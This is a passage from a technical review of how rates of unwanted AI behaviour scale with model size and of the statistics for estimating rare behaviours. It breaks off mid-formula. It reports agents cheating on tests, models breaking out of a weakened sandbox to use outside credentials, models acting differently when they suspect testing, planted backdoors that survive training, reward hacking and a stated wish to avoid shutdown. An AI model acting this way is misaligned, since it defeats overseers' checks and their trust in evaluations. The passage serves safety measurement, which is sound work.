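Most runs were all-or-nothing. The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with the model switching to the alternative tool on none of the rules, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. Someone comparing one trained model per size could easily mistake this luck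 for an effect of size.

The threshold was about the same for models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. If that also holds for large models, size would matter mostly by changing how often the behavior occurs at the start. But 85 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to their game and training recipe. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the threshold, and a KL penalty raised it by about half. The claim that a behavior must occur and succeed often enough is better supported than the exact threshold.

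### Average reward does not always predict the direction

A behavior can also become more common even when outputs that show it score worse on average. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones were slightly less likely to be correct, yet the average length rose from 585 tokens to more than 2,000 in 40 training steps.

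The reason lies in how a change to the network's parameters changes its outputs. Lin and colleagues split the model's possible changes into independent directions. Let z_k and r_k measure how strongly length and reward each vary along direction k, and let μ_k measure how sensitive the outputs are to a step in that direction. In the simplest form of training, the initial change in length is

Σ_k μ_k z_k r_k

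whereas the average relation between length and reward gives every direction the same weight. For example, suppose z_k r_k is +0.01 in one very sensitive direction, where μ_k = 100, and adds up to -0.05 over the others, where μ_k = 1. The average relation is negative (-0.04), but length rises because 100 × 0.01 - 0.05 = +0.95.

The formula correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter in all three settings tested, including one where the prompt asked for a direct answer and length fell from 29 tokens to 8. Length is not a yes-or-no behavior, and all three settings used the same small model. Even so, a developer can't safely assume that a behavior will fade just because outputs containing it get lower reward on average.

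### Task success and unwanted behavior

Most of this evidence concerns success at tasks, which differs from unwanted behavior in several ways.

A task reward always favors success, but it may favor an unwanted behavior, penalize it or ignore it. For example, an agent that cheats gets the full reward if the automatic check misses the cheating and nothing if the check catches it. Training can therefore encourage cheating on some prompts and discourage it on others, depending on how good the checks are.

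A model may also fail a task every time because it lacks the ability, whatever the training rewards. Many unwanted behaviors, such as agreeing with users to flatter them, need little skill, so a task the model never solves is a poor guide to whether it will stop behaving this way. Some forms of cheating do require skill, and a larger model may be the first to succeed at them often enough for training to reinforce them.

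Penalized behaviors also disappear slowly, because the training signal shrinks in proportion to p(1 - p). In an idealized model that chooses between two outputs and has no KL penalty, a small p then follows

1 / p = 1 / p_start + c × training time

where c depends on the reward difference and the learning rate. Reducing the rate from 10% to 1% raises 1/p by 90. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% raises it by 900, so that takes ten times as long. Real training can suppress a behavior faster, for example by penalizing something related that is more common. But a penalty alone gives little reason to expect a rate of exactly zero.

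### Sycophancy and model size

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence about unwanted behavior and model size. The researchers used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and gave the questions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. These models had gone through zero to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

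Some of the questions tested sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In these, a user described themselves and then asked for the model's opinion. Larger models matched the user's view more often, and at 52 billion parameters they did so in over 90% of answers to questions about philosophy and research on language processing. The rate was similar with any amount of RLHF, including none. On other questions, more RLHF made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

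Later studies did not find the same trend in every model family. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models rose by about 20 percentage points as the models grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 as they grew to 540 billion. Training on instructions raised it further, while a short round of training on examples whose answers did not depend on the user's opinion lowered it. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models, though some of the post-trained ones were sycophantic.

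The preferences used in training can favor sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and the models that score answers sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. This fits the theory that a behavior's rate follows the reward, but it does not support the claim that larger models become sycophantic whatever their training.

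The overall rate can also rise without polarization. Suppose a model always gives its own opinion, and half of the users share it. The model matches the user 50% of the time overall, but its rate on each prompt is either zero or one. If it then becomes completely sycophantic, the overall rate doubles to 100% because the prompts at zero move to one, and no prompt started in between.

For the same reason, the flat trend with RLHF in the 2022 results doesn't show that RLHF left the rates on individual prompts unchanged. It could have raised sycophancy on some prompts and lowered it on others. An overall rate of 90% limits how much the rates can vary, because at most 20% of the prompts can then have a rate of 50% or less.

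Different unwanted outputs can follow different trends. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 models, false answers fell from 53% to 12%, while risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%.

### Current rates of cheating and sandbox violations

Current models do not have similar, extreme rates of unwanted behavior on the same test. They should if these rates generally went to zero or one in capable models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The last column of the table gives the largest number of scenarios in which a model could have cheated every time, assuming each scenario had the same number of runs.

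| Model | Runs with cheating | Scenarios with constant cheating, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15 |

Under that assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra can't have cheated in more than 20% of its runs on any one scenario. Each of the other rates is consistent with very different patterns across scenarios. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat in 62.8% of runs on every scenario, or almost always in 15 or 16 scenarios and never in the rest.

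The developers don't disclose the sizes of these models, which also differ in training and release date, so the tracker can't show how size affects cheating. It does show that a strong model can have a low cheating rate, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both have low rates and are among the most capable models available.

Rates can also change quickly between releases from one developer. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The odds fell by a factor of about 20 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

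Extrapolating from earlier models up to Mythos 5 could not have predicted that fall without accounting for what changed in training. Part of the fall may also be specific to tests. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. These are again overall rates, so they don't show whether the remaining 3.1% comes from a few scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 would break the rules every time or from many in which it has a small chance of breaking them.

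## Can behavior rates in larger models be predicted from smaller ones?

Evaluators can sometimes forecast a behavior's rate in the next larger model in a family, but they can seldom use a few small models to make a useful forecast of a rare behavior in a model ten times their size. Sampling noise alone can make the forecast very uncertain, and the trend may bend or reverse beyond the largest model measured.

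### Extending a line

To forecast a rate, an evaluator measures it at several sizes with the same prompts and sampling settings, converts each rate to log-odds and fits a straight line:

log-odds = a + b × ln N

N is the number of parameters in billions and b is the slope. Extending the line gives the larger model's projected log-odds, which convert back to a rate through 1 / (1 + exp(-log-odds)). To test the line, the evaluator fits it only to the smaller models, forecasts the larger model's rate and then measures the actual rate.

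Suppose three models from one family each produce 1,000 outputs.

| Size | Outputs with the behavior | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 | 0.2% | -6.21 |
| 3B | 5 | 0.5% | -5.29 |
| 8B | 12 | 1.2% | -4.41 |

Fitting with more weight on the more precise measurements gives a = -6.24 and b = 0.875. Since ln 70 is 4.25, the projection for a 70B model is -6.24 + 0.875 × 4.25 = -2.52, which corresponds to a rate of about 7%.

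The uncertainty comes from the small counts. Log-odds estimated from n independent samples have a variance of about 1 / (n p(1 - p)). If w_i is the inverse of that variance at size i, x_i is ln N at that size and x̄ is the weighted average of the x_i, then

variance of the projection at x = 1 / Σ w_i + (x - x̄)² / Σ w_i (x_i - x̄)²

In the example, the variance is 0.05 + 0.77 = 0.82, so the standard error is 0.91. The 95% interval runs from -4.30 to -0.74 in log-odds, or about 1% to 32%, and it is this wide even if the straight line is exactly right. Nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, which grows with the square of the distance. On a log scale, the step from 8B to 70B is longer than the measured range from 1B to 8B. Drawing 10,000 samples per size would narrow the interval to between 4% and 12%.

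A held-out test is weak when the forecast is this uncertain. For a 30B model, the same line gives a rate of 3.7%, with an interval from about 1% to 12%. If the 30B model had a rate of 1.2%, the same as the 8B model, the result would fall inside the interval and the line would pass the test, even though the rate might have stopped rising.

The choice of curve matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the small models. A line fitted to the logarithm of the rate gives 8% at 70B, almost the same as a line fitted to the log-odds. At one trillion parameters, the log-odds line gives 45% and the log-rate line gives 80%, and at slightly larger sizes the log-rate line passes 100%. The three small models aren't enough to tell which curve is better, because the curves are almost identical at low rates.

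### Trends that turn around

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. One of its eleven winning tasks was hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt contains worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that judges bets by their outcomes would get every example right but the final question wrong. Larger models made this mistake more often, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that it did better.

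Performance that falls as models get larger can rise again at still larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on all eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

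Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task", such as judging a bet by its outcome. In their explanation, small models can't do either task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models learn to ignore it. They did not test this, and with only four PaLM sizes, each U-shape is based on few points. Adding one worked example to the prompt also changed the four remaining downward trends to U-shaped or flat ones, so a trend can depend on the prompt as much as on the models.

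A trend can reverse for the worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that resistance to prompt injection, in which the input text contains new instructions for the model, first improved with size and then declined. The paper also questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. If it doesn't, GPT-4's result on hindsight neglect may reflect a change in training rather than a reversal in the effect of size.

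More recently, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. A line fitted to the log-odds of the three smaller models projects a higher rate, 19%, at 27B. With a few hundred prompts per model, sampling noise could explain much of that gap, so the result neither confirms nor clearly refutes the linear trend. The larger models often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, while the 1B model refused.

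The smallest model in a family can be a particularly poor guide to how the larger ones behave. In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose one of four actions in each of 100 scenarios after seeing a record of earlier behavior. Adding one sentence that asked them to stay consistent with that record raised the rate of unsafe choices by 14 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 98 in Sonnet 4.6 and 91 in Opus 4.7. These models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

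A training method's effect can also reverse in larger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training for consistency reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, the training reduced it in none of the runs and raised it by 23% on average.

Averages can hide reversals of this kind. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, overall accuracy mostly rose with size, but every model family did worse on some subtasks as it grew. The decline was not steady in 87% of the 171 combinations of family and subtask where one occurred. Some subtasks have only about 20 questions, so this is probably due in part to noise. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger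 models did worse on 4% to 11% of the problems in each benchmark. On those problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters scored 28 points higher on average. That gap is probably exaggerated, because selecting problems where small models did better also selects their lucky results.

### Same data, different dominant behavior

Reinforcement learning can make models of two sizes settle on different behaviors even when they were trained on the same data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in three recognizable formats, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school math problems.

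After reinforcement learning, each model produced almost all of its outputs in a single format. The 150M model used the simpler code format, while the 1B model, trained on the same mixture, used ordinary language, which had been its least common format beforehand. The rate of code use therefore approached one in the smaller model and zero in the larger one.

In theory, whether a behavior becomes more or less common depends on its reward advantage. If the larger model can solve more problems in ordinary language, code may have an advantage in the smaller model but a disadvantage in the larger one. In most runs, the winning format was the one in which the model was most accurate at the start, so measuring the success rate within each format could predict the outcome better than extrapolating the format's rate.

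Behavior rates in smaller models don't always predict those in larger ones. Two runs of 150M-parameter models started with a similar mix of formats, with roughly 62% of solutions in one code format and 28% in the other. One run settled on the rarer, more accurate format. The other run, whose pretraining had included twice as much data in the more common format, settled on that format and lost accuracy. The study covers only two model sizes and only solution formats, but it shows that neither the starting rate nor a smaller model's final rate is enough to predict the outcome.

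### Clusters of training runs

Most studies train only one model at each size, and that model may not be typical. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in random seed. The networks learned to add numbers up to a certain length and were then tested on longer ones. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that mostly succeeded and a cluster that mostly failed. As size increased, the chance of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

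They found similar clusters in real language models. To avoid training each model from scratch, they replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with random values and continued training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the 0.5B models split into two clusters. Some scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around or above 25%. The 0.5B clusters also appeared in the models' loss, a continuous measure, so they did not arise just because accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong.

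If runs fall into a high cluster with chance s, a high rate h and a low rate l, the average rate over seeds is

average rate = s × h + (1 - s) × l

Suppose every training run produces a model with a behavior rate of either 90% or 1%, and the share of runs with the high rate rises from 10% at 1B parameters to 20% at 3B, 35% at 8B and 80% at 70B. An evaluator with one run per size has a 47% chance of seeing only the low rate in the three small models. The trend line would then be flat at 1%, but the 70B model would probably have a rate of 90%. Collecting more outputs from the same three models would not help. Training more models with different seeds would help, but slowly, since five runs at 3B would still all have the low rate about a third of the time.

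Clusters can also explain some reversals. In one synthetic counting task, fewer runs succeeded over some ranges of model size, so average accuracy fell even though the accuracy of successful runs kept rising. Reusing a seed at every size doesn't remove the problem, because one seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes. The language-model experiment used only two sizes and an artificial way of creating new runs, so it can't show how common such clusters are in ordinary training.

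Variation between seeds makes predictions less certain even without clusters. In the example with rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.2%, suppose the seed shifts each model's log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 8B run could then easily have had a rate of 0.7% or 2%, and the 95% interval for a single 70B model widens from 1–32% to 0.4–63%.

### The effort to correct a behavior

A behavior can become more common with size and still be easy to train away. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, separates the two by defining an "alignment burden", the effort needed to bring a risk down to a fixed target:

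burden = a_r × N^(α_r)

The exponent α_r describes how the correction effort for risk r grows with model size, not how often the behavior occurs. If effort is measured in computation and the budget is proportional to model size, an exponent below 1 means that correction takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow.

Canale measured both quantities in a pilot with the seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was based on the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B. The targets were for the model to match the user's stated view at most 55% of the time, give false answers at most 10% of the time, and choose risky answers, such as ones that seek power, at most 5% of the time. To correct the behaviors, Canale trained only a small set of added weights. A run had to meet its target at two checkpoints in a row without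 losing more than two points on MMLU.

Before scoring the models on the test questions, Canale registered the targets, the fitting method and a rule for classifying the results. A result would be classified as "scaling helps" if the whole confidence interval for the exponent lay below 0.9, "keeps pace" if it lay between 0.9 and 1.1, and "alignment debt" if it lay above 1.1. Any other result would be undetermined. The registration did not include a forecast of the models' rates.

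| Risk | Rate before correction, 0.5B to 72B | Exponent of correction effort | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | rose from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| False answers | fell from 53% to 12% | -0.05 | -0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |

The exponents do not match how the rates change with model size. Risky answers were about as common at every size, yet doubling the model's size cut the number of training examples needed to correct them by about 30%. For false answers, larger models had an advantage partly because they started closer to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the result became undetermined.

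The overall rates also combine different trends. On questions about philosophy and language research, sycophancy was already close to its maximum at 1.5B to 3B parameters, so most of the later rise came from political questions. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 underlying questions, and a different set of questions could have given a different curve.

The sycophancy result also shows that a single seed can create an apparent jump in difficulty. The registered plan had three seeds at most sizes but only one at 72B, and that run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. A fit to the smaller models had predicted fewer, which suggested that correction suddenly became harder at 72B. After seeing this, Canale added two more seeds at that size. Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, within the range predicted from the smaller models, and the apparent jump disappeared. The exponent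 fell from 0.89 to 0.83, but its interval, from 0.52 to 1.15, still left the result undetermined.

A fourth test used post-trained models from 0.5B to 14B with a planted backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Training on examples that contained the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples at every size. When the examples didn't contain the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes. That left too few successful removals to estimate an exponent, so this risk was also undetermined.

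Even the two clear results depend on the range of model sizes used in the fit. The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rise to 0.63 and 0.59 when only models from 7B up are included. Canale proves that the exponent must rise in this way when a total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. The same mathematics applies to a rare behavior whose rate is constant on most prompts but grows with model size on a few. Suppose its overall rate is 1% + 0.01% × N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. A power law fitted at 1B, 3B and 8B projects 1.2% at 70B and 1.3% at one trillion parameters, while the true rates are 1.7% and 11%. Measuring the two groups of prompts separately would reveal the growth in much smaller models.

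### Forecasts that worked

OpenAI made one of the best-known successful forecasts while training GPT-4. Using models with at most a thousandth of its training compute, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from the programming test HumanEval, and registered the predictions before training ended. The formula was

average of -ln(pass rate) = α × C^(-k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Predictions were very accurate for the group shown in the report and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

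This prediction succeeded under favorable conditions. OpenAI controlled the training of all the models and included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The formula also assumes that the pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows, which is reasonable for solvable programming problems but not for refusals or flattery.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) extended this approach to rarer successes by sampling small models so many times that it could measure success rates ordinary tests record as zero. With these measurements, many apparent jumps in ability became steady improvements that a formula could fit. Some curves still accelerated faster than the standard formula allows, so even a precisely measured rate may not follow the expected curve.

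Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 35% while that of one wrong option rises from 25% to 40%, the model's top choice changes from right to wrong. An evaluator would have to forecast both probabilities to predict the score. The same problem affects any test that measures a behavior by checking which of two answer letters is more likely.

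Small errors also grow as predictions extend to much larger models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the pretraining loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss at 268 million. To do this, they had to tune training settings such as the learning rate carefully. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no regular trend, but trying 256 gave an accurate one.

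Lourie and colleagues then repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 training runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but spread far apart when extended to larger ones. Each curve approaches a floor that scaling cannot lower, and the small models' losses were still too far above it to show where it was. The study measured loss, not behavior, but a behavior rate that eventually levels off poses the same problem. They recommend relying on comparisons close to the measured sizes, and cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks followed a reliable trend.

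Forecasting only the next larger model is easier. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect, for example, a harmful request. It measured a probe's error as the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one. Fits to the smaller models in a family predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. These margins can be large relative to the error itself, which on one task fell to 0.056 in the largest model.

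The slopes also differed between families. On the same task, each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3, so three doublings would cut it by 56% and 20% respectively. Probe error measures how easily a classifier can detect something, not how often a model does it. Wu and Wei therefore provide a good example of a held-out test, but no evidence that behavior rates are equally predictable.

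### When extrapolation is defensible

A forecast needs the same controls as any comparison by size, starting with one family and one training recipe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones varied less within families than between them, though it compared too few models for statistical significance. Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, with a base model at each. Few public families meet these requirements. Pythia's models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order, but the Qwen2.5 models differ in design and pretraining settings as well as size.

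The behavior must also be frequent enough to measure at every size. Canale calculates that with five evenly spaced sizes over a factor of 100, the 95% margin of error on a slope is 0.87 times the typical scatter around the line. For a margin of 0.1, the scatter in log-odds can be at most about 0.11. Sampling noise alone produces that much scatter when the behavior occurs about 80 times per size, which takes 80,000 samples if its rate is 0.1%. Lourie and colleagues could train 1,024 models of 34 million parameters with the compute needed for one model of a billion. But a model that small may never show the behavior, or may be too weak to understand the test.

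Training several seeds at each size shows whether runs scatter around one rate or fall into clusters. If they form clusters, the evaluator should forecast the chance that a run falls into each cluster instead of the average rate. A developer usually trains only one large model, so the forecast's interval must also include the variation between seeds at the large size.

Finally, the evaluator should record a forecast for a held-out larger model before measuring it, with an interval narrow enough to exclude a flat or reversed trend. If the measured rate falls inside the interval, the result supports extrapolating to a similar further increase in size under the same training recipe. It provides little evidence about a model a hundred times larger or one trained with a different reward.

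Outside evaluators can seldom meet these conditions when a commercial model's size and training recipe are undisclosed, but developers can meet more of them. Before training a large model, a developer could post-train several smaller versions with the planned recipe, measure cheating or sycophancy in each, and register a forecast for the large model, as OpenAI did for programming problems.

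## How can evaluators estimate rare behaviors in the model itself?

Once a model exists, evaluators can test it directly instead of relying on a trend across sizes. Plain sampling works well for common behaviors, but measuring a behavior that occurs once in a million answers takes millions of samples. Several newer methods need fewer samples but rely on assumptions that are often hard to check.

### When a test finds no cases

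If a behavior has rate p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 - p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the usual upper limit after a test with no cases:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 samples without a case, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the corresponding limit for 100,000 samples as about 0.003%. A service that answers a billion messages a day would produce a one-in-a-million behavior about 1,000 times a day, and ruling out that rate takes about three million samples with no cases.

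Measuring the rate of a rare behavior takes more samples than detecting it once. If the behavior occurs at rate p, the standard error from n samples is about 1 / √(np) times the rate, where np is the expected number of cases. With ten expected cases, the standard error is about 32% of the rate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes a million samples to expect ten cases.

The limit of 3 / n also requires independent samples. Suppose the 1,000 samples come from 50 prompts with 20 samples each. If the behavior always or never occurs on a given prompt, the repeats add no information, and the limit rises to 5.8%.

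*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that small tests can miss rare harmful answers. The researchers gave five post-trained open models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model may therefore have a small but nonzero rate of harmful answers on many prompts where an ordinary test finds none.

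However, another model graded these answers, and grading mistakes matter more as the behavior gets rarer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never gives a harmful one. Evaluators can't measure a rate far below their grader's rate of false alarms unless someone checks the flagged answers.

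### Dividing samples between prompts and repeats

An evaluator who wants the overall rate has to choose how many prompts to use and how often to repeat each one. With m randomly chosen prompts and K samples per prompt, the law of total variance gives

variance of the estimate = between-prompt variance / m + average within-prompt variance / (m × K)

Sampling the same prompts again shrinks only the within-prompt part. The table applies the formula to 2,000 samples from the two models in the earlier example. Both cheat on 5% of attempts, but one cheats evenly across prompts while the other always cheats on the same few.

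| Prompts × samples per prompt | Standard error, even model | Standard error, all-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 × 20 | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 × 100 | 0.5 points | 4.9 points |

An evaluator who treated the samples as independent would report an error of 0.5 points in every case.

If new prompts cost nothing extra, using more of them is always at least as good as repeating old ones. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as drawing one sample, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

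K = √(c × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

For example, if half the variance is between prompts and half is between samples of the same prompt, and adding a prompt takes as many resources as drawing 25 samples, the evaluator should draw five samples per prompt. By the same formula, the evaluator should use more prompts and fewer samples per prompt for a more polarized model. But an evaluator who wants to know which prompts cause a behavior, and how often, still has to estimate the rate on each prompt.

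### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses per-prompt rates from a small test to forecast how the same model will behave when it receives many more prompts. The method extrapolates over the number of queries, not over model size.

They begin by estimating the rate p on each prompt. In their main tests, they did this by computing the probability that the model gives to one fixed harmful answer, which is much cheaper than sampling. They then turn each rate into a score:

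ψ = -ln(-ln p)

The score is -2.6 for a rate of one in a million, -1.5 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share S of prompts scoring above ψ falls exponentially at the high end. This means that

ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth highest. To forecast the highest rate among n prompts, they set S to 1 / n and solve for the score:

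ψ = -(ln n + b) / a

The formula p = exp(-exp(-ψ)) turns this score back into a rate.

Suppose the tenth-highest rate in 1,000 prompts is 0.1%, the highest is 1%, and the line passes through both points. Between them, -ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line continues, -ln p falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast for the highest rate is 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

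Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They also forecast the share of prompts with a rate above a threshold, and the chance of at least one instance of the behavior when the model answers each prompt once. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

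| Measure | Top-ten line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest rate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the highest rate that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in the chance of at least one case | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. It overestimates more often than it underestimates, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

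Small rates can add up to a large risk across many prompts, even when the highest rate is low. If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated useful harmful instructions. They used the results to forecast the highest rate of such answers for any prompt among up to 10,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed the highest rate would be the same as in the smaller set of prompts. This is encouraging, but the test covers only behaviors common enough to appear in a few hundred samples per prompt.

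The line can only extend a pattern that appears in the small test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always triggers a behavior and the others never do. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of missing every triggering prompt. All the measured rates would then be zero, which has no finite score, so there would be nothing to fit. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but users may start asking for different things.

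### Reweighting samples from another model

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model in which the behavior is more common and then corrects for the difference. Let t(y) be the probability of answer y under the tested model and s(y) its probability under the second model. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ t(y) h(y) = Σ s(y) × [t(y) / s(y)] × h(y)

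The last expression is an average over the second model's answers. An evaluator can therefore draw k answers from the second model and compute

estimate of p = (1 / k) Σ_i h(y_i) × t(y_i) / s(y_i)

Suppose a behavior has a rate of 0.01% in the tested model and 20% in the second model, and every answer that shows it has the same weight, t(y) / s(y) = 0.0005. In 100 answers from the second model, about 20 would show the behavior, which gives an estimate of 20 × 0.0005 / 100 = 0.01%. The standard error would be 20% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 250,000 answers to reach the same standard error.

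In practice, the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate, so the savings are much smaller. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They compared 1,000 weighted samples per request with 10,000 plain ones, leaving out requests for which plain sampling found no cases. Their lowest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion, were therefore not checked directly.

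The estimate is unbiased only if the second model can produce every answer in which the tested model shows the behavior. Even then, a typical estimate can be far too low. Suppose a coding agent cheats by writing the expected results into its program in 1 of 10,000 runs and by deleting a test in 1 of 100,000. If the second model cheats often but almost always deletes tests, most estimates will be close to 1 in 100,000, about one-eleventh of the true rate. The average over many repetitions would still be correct because, very occasionally, a run with the expected results written in would appear and receive an enormous weight.

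An estimate may also be accurate for only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues made 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the rewording with the highest rate. Rates often shifted by several powers of ten between wordings.

Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, mixes the two models instead of reweighting answers. At every token, it combines their logits:

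mixed logit = α × tested model's logit + (1 - α) × second model's logit

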